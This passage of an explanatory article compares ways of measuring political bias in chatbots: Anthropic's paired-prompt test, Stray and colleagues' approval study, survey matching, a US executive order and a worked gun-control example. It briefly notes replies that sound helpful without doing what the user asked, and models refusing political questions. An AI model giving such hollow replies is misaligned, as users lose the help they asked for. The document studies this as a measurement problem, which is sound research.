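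Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic measures refusals and the acknowledgement of opposing views separately, so a model can score high for even-handedness without presenting both sides in each reply. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in only 46% of its replies.

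A good score on Anthropic's 2025 test doesn't mean that both sides like the model's default replies equally. In the study by Stray and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had an approval of 0.64 from conservatives and 0.70 from liberals. The two tests used different versions of Claude, and Anthropic's included the company's standing instructions to the chatbot, which may explain some of the difference in results. But a chatbot could write equally good essays for both parties on request and still lean left when a user asks an open question.

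Anthropic also tried other judges, including GPT-5, which agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. But judges that agree can still make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a disagreement in which GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed even though one sounded helpful without doing what the user had asked. Outsiders can check such cases because Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions.

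OpenAI's test varies prompts by ideology and by how charged they are, an approach that Stray and colleagues adapted for their own prompts. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), GPT-5 had less political bias than any earlier OpenAI model by the company's own measure. But the later GPT-5.4 still had the widest gap in approval between liberals and conservatives of the five defaults that Stray and colleagues tested.

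### What the tests would count as perfect

The table compares these tests with survey matching.

| Test | What it measures | Who judges | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey matching | How often the model gives each answer | No one, since a formula compares the answers with a poll | The same shares as the population |
| Maximum equal approval | How much each side approves of a reply | People on both sides | The highest approval that both sides give equally |
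| Perceived slant | Which party a reply seems to favour | A sample of the public | No lean toward either party |
| Coverage | How many views a reply represents | People who hold those views | Every view represented |
| Anthropic's paired prompts | Whether opposite requests get equal help | A language model | Every pair treated alike |

Fisher and colleagues doubt that any perfect score would amount to neutrality. They argue that complete neutrality is impossible and propose eight ways to approximate it. Some apply to single answers, some to whole AI systems, and one to the range of systems on the market. For example, a chatbot can refuse a question or present several reasonable views, and users can choose among chatbots with different leanings. Hall sees the appeal of such a choice, because no company would dictate values to everyone, but worries that people would pick chatbots that only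 tell them what they already believe.

The US government's requirement doesn't set a score either. The executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025) allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", models must be nonpartisan, and developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into the models' answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Guidance from the Office of Management and Budget in December 2025 tells agencies to put these principles into contracts, collect documentation from vendors and give users a way to report violations.

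Neither document makes public opinion the standard. Free Systems criticised the government's effort for not yet offering a way to define or measure ideological bias. A developer who trained a chatbot to support a policy in 60% of conversations might break the order's rule, since the chatbot would favour a side by design and users wouldn't know why.

### One question about guns

Stray et al. and Poole-Dayan et al. both asked, in identical words, whether the government should tighten gun control or protect broad gun rights under the Second Amendment. The table lists the likely results for four ways of answering, predicted from how the tests work. Nobody has run all four tests on the same replies.

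| Way of answering | Survey matching | Equal approval | Perceived slant | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One side per user, in the poll's proportions | Perfect | Poor | Slanted in each reply | About 1 of 6 views |
| One paragraph for each side | Depends on a forced choice | Good | Little | Perhaps 2 of 6 |
| Refusal | Often left out of the score | Poor | Possibly none | 0 of 6 |
| A summary of all six views | Depends on a forced choice | Uncertain | Uncertain | Up to 6 of 6 |

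The approval scores for one-sided replies give a rough idea of what a proportional chatbot would cost its users. Suppose 61% of people want stricter laws and the rest oppose them, and one-sided replies about guns get the same approval as the average across the 20 issues. The average approval of a chatbot that argues for stricter laws 61% of the time would be

Supporters: 0.61 × 0.75 + 0.39 × 0.48 ≈ 0.64

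Opponents: 0.61 × 0.47 + 0.39 × 0.74 ≈ 0.58

The balanced reply averaged 0.69 and 0.68 with the two sides, so both would like it better than the proportional chatbot. The majority would prefer proportional answers only if it made up more than about 78% of the public, and the minority's approval would then be even lower. This is a strong practical argument against the proportional reading if the goal is a chatbot that both sides trust.

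Anthropic's test compares replies to a pair of opposite requests, so it can't be used on any of these replies alone. A chatbot that refused to say anything about guns would treat both requests alike, which is one reason to count refusals separately.

### Where polls are still useful

Someone who rejects survey matching still needs to know what people disagree about, and polls can show this. Repeated polls can also show when a dispute fades or a new one starts. Anthropic weighted every pair of prompts equally, but suggests that an ideal test might weight topics by current public opinion. Similar weights could partly correct OpinionQA's uneven mix of topics.

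Survey data can also help developers decide which views a reply should include. Stray and colleagues suggest proportionally representative clustering. If a reply has room for k positions and the survey has n respondents, this method guarantees representation to any group of at least n/k people with sufficiently similar views. With 900 respondents and room for three positions, the threshold is 300 people. The developer still has to choose k, and a view held by a tenth of the public is guaranteed a place only if the reply has room for at least ten positions.

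Tests with human judges also need survey data about the judges. Stray and colleagues asked participants for their position on each issue before showing them a reply, because approval from both sides means little if the researchers don't know who is on which side. They also recruited extra conservatives after finding too few in their pilot studies. Without such checks, a company could report high approval for its chatbot from a panel that mostly shared the chatbot's views.
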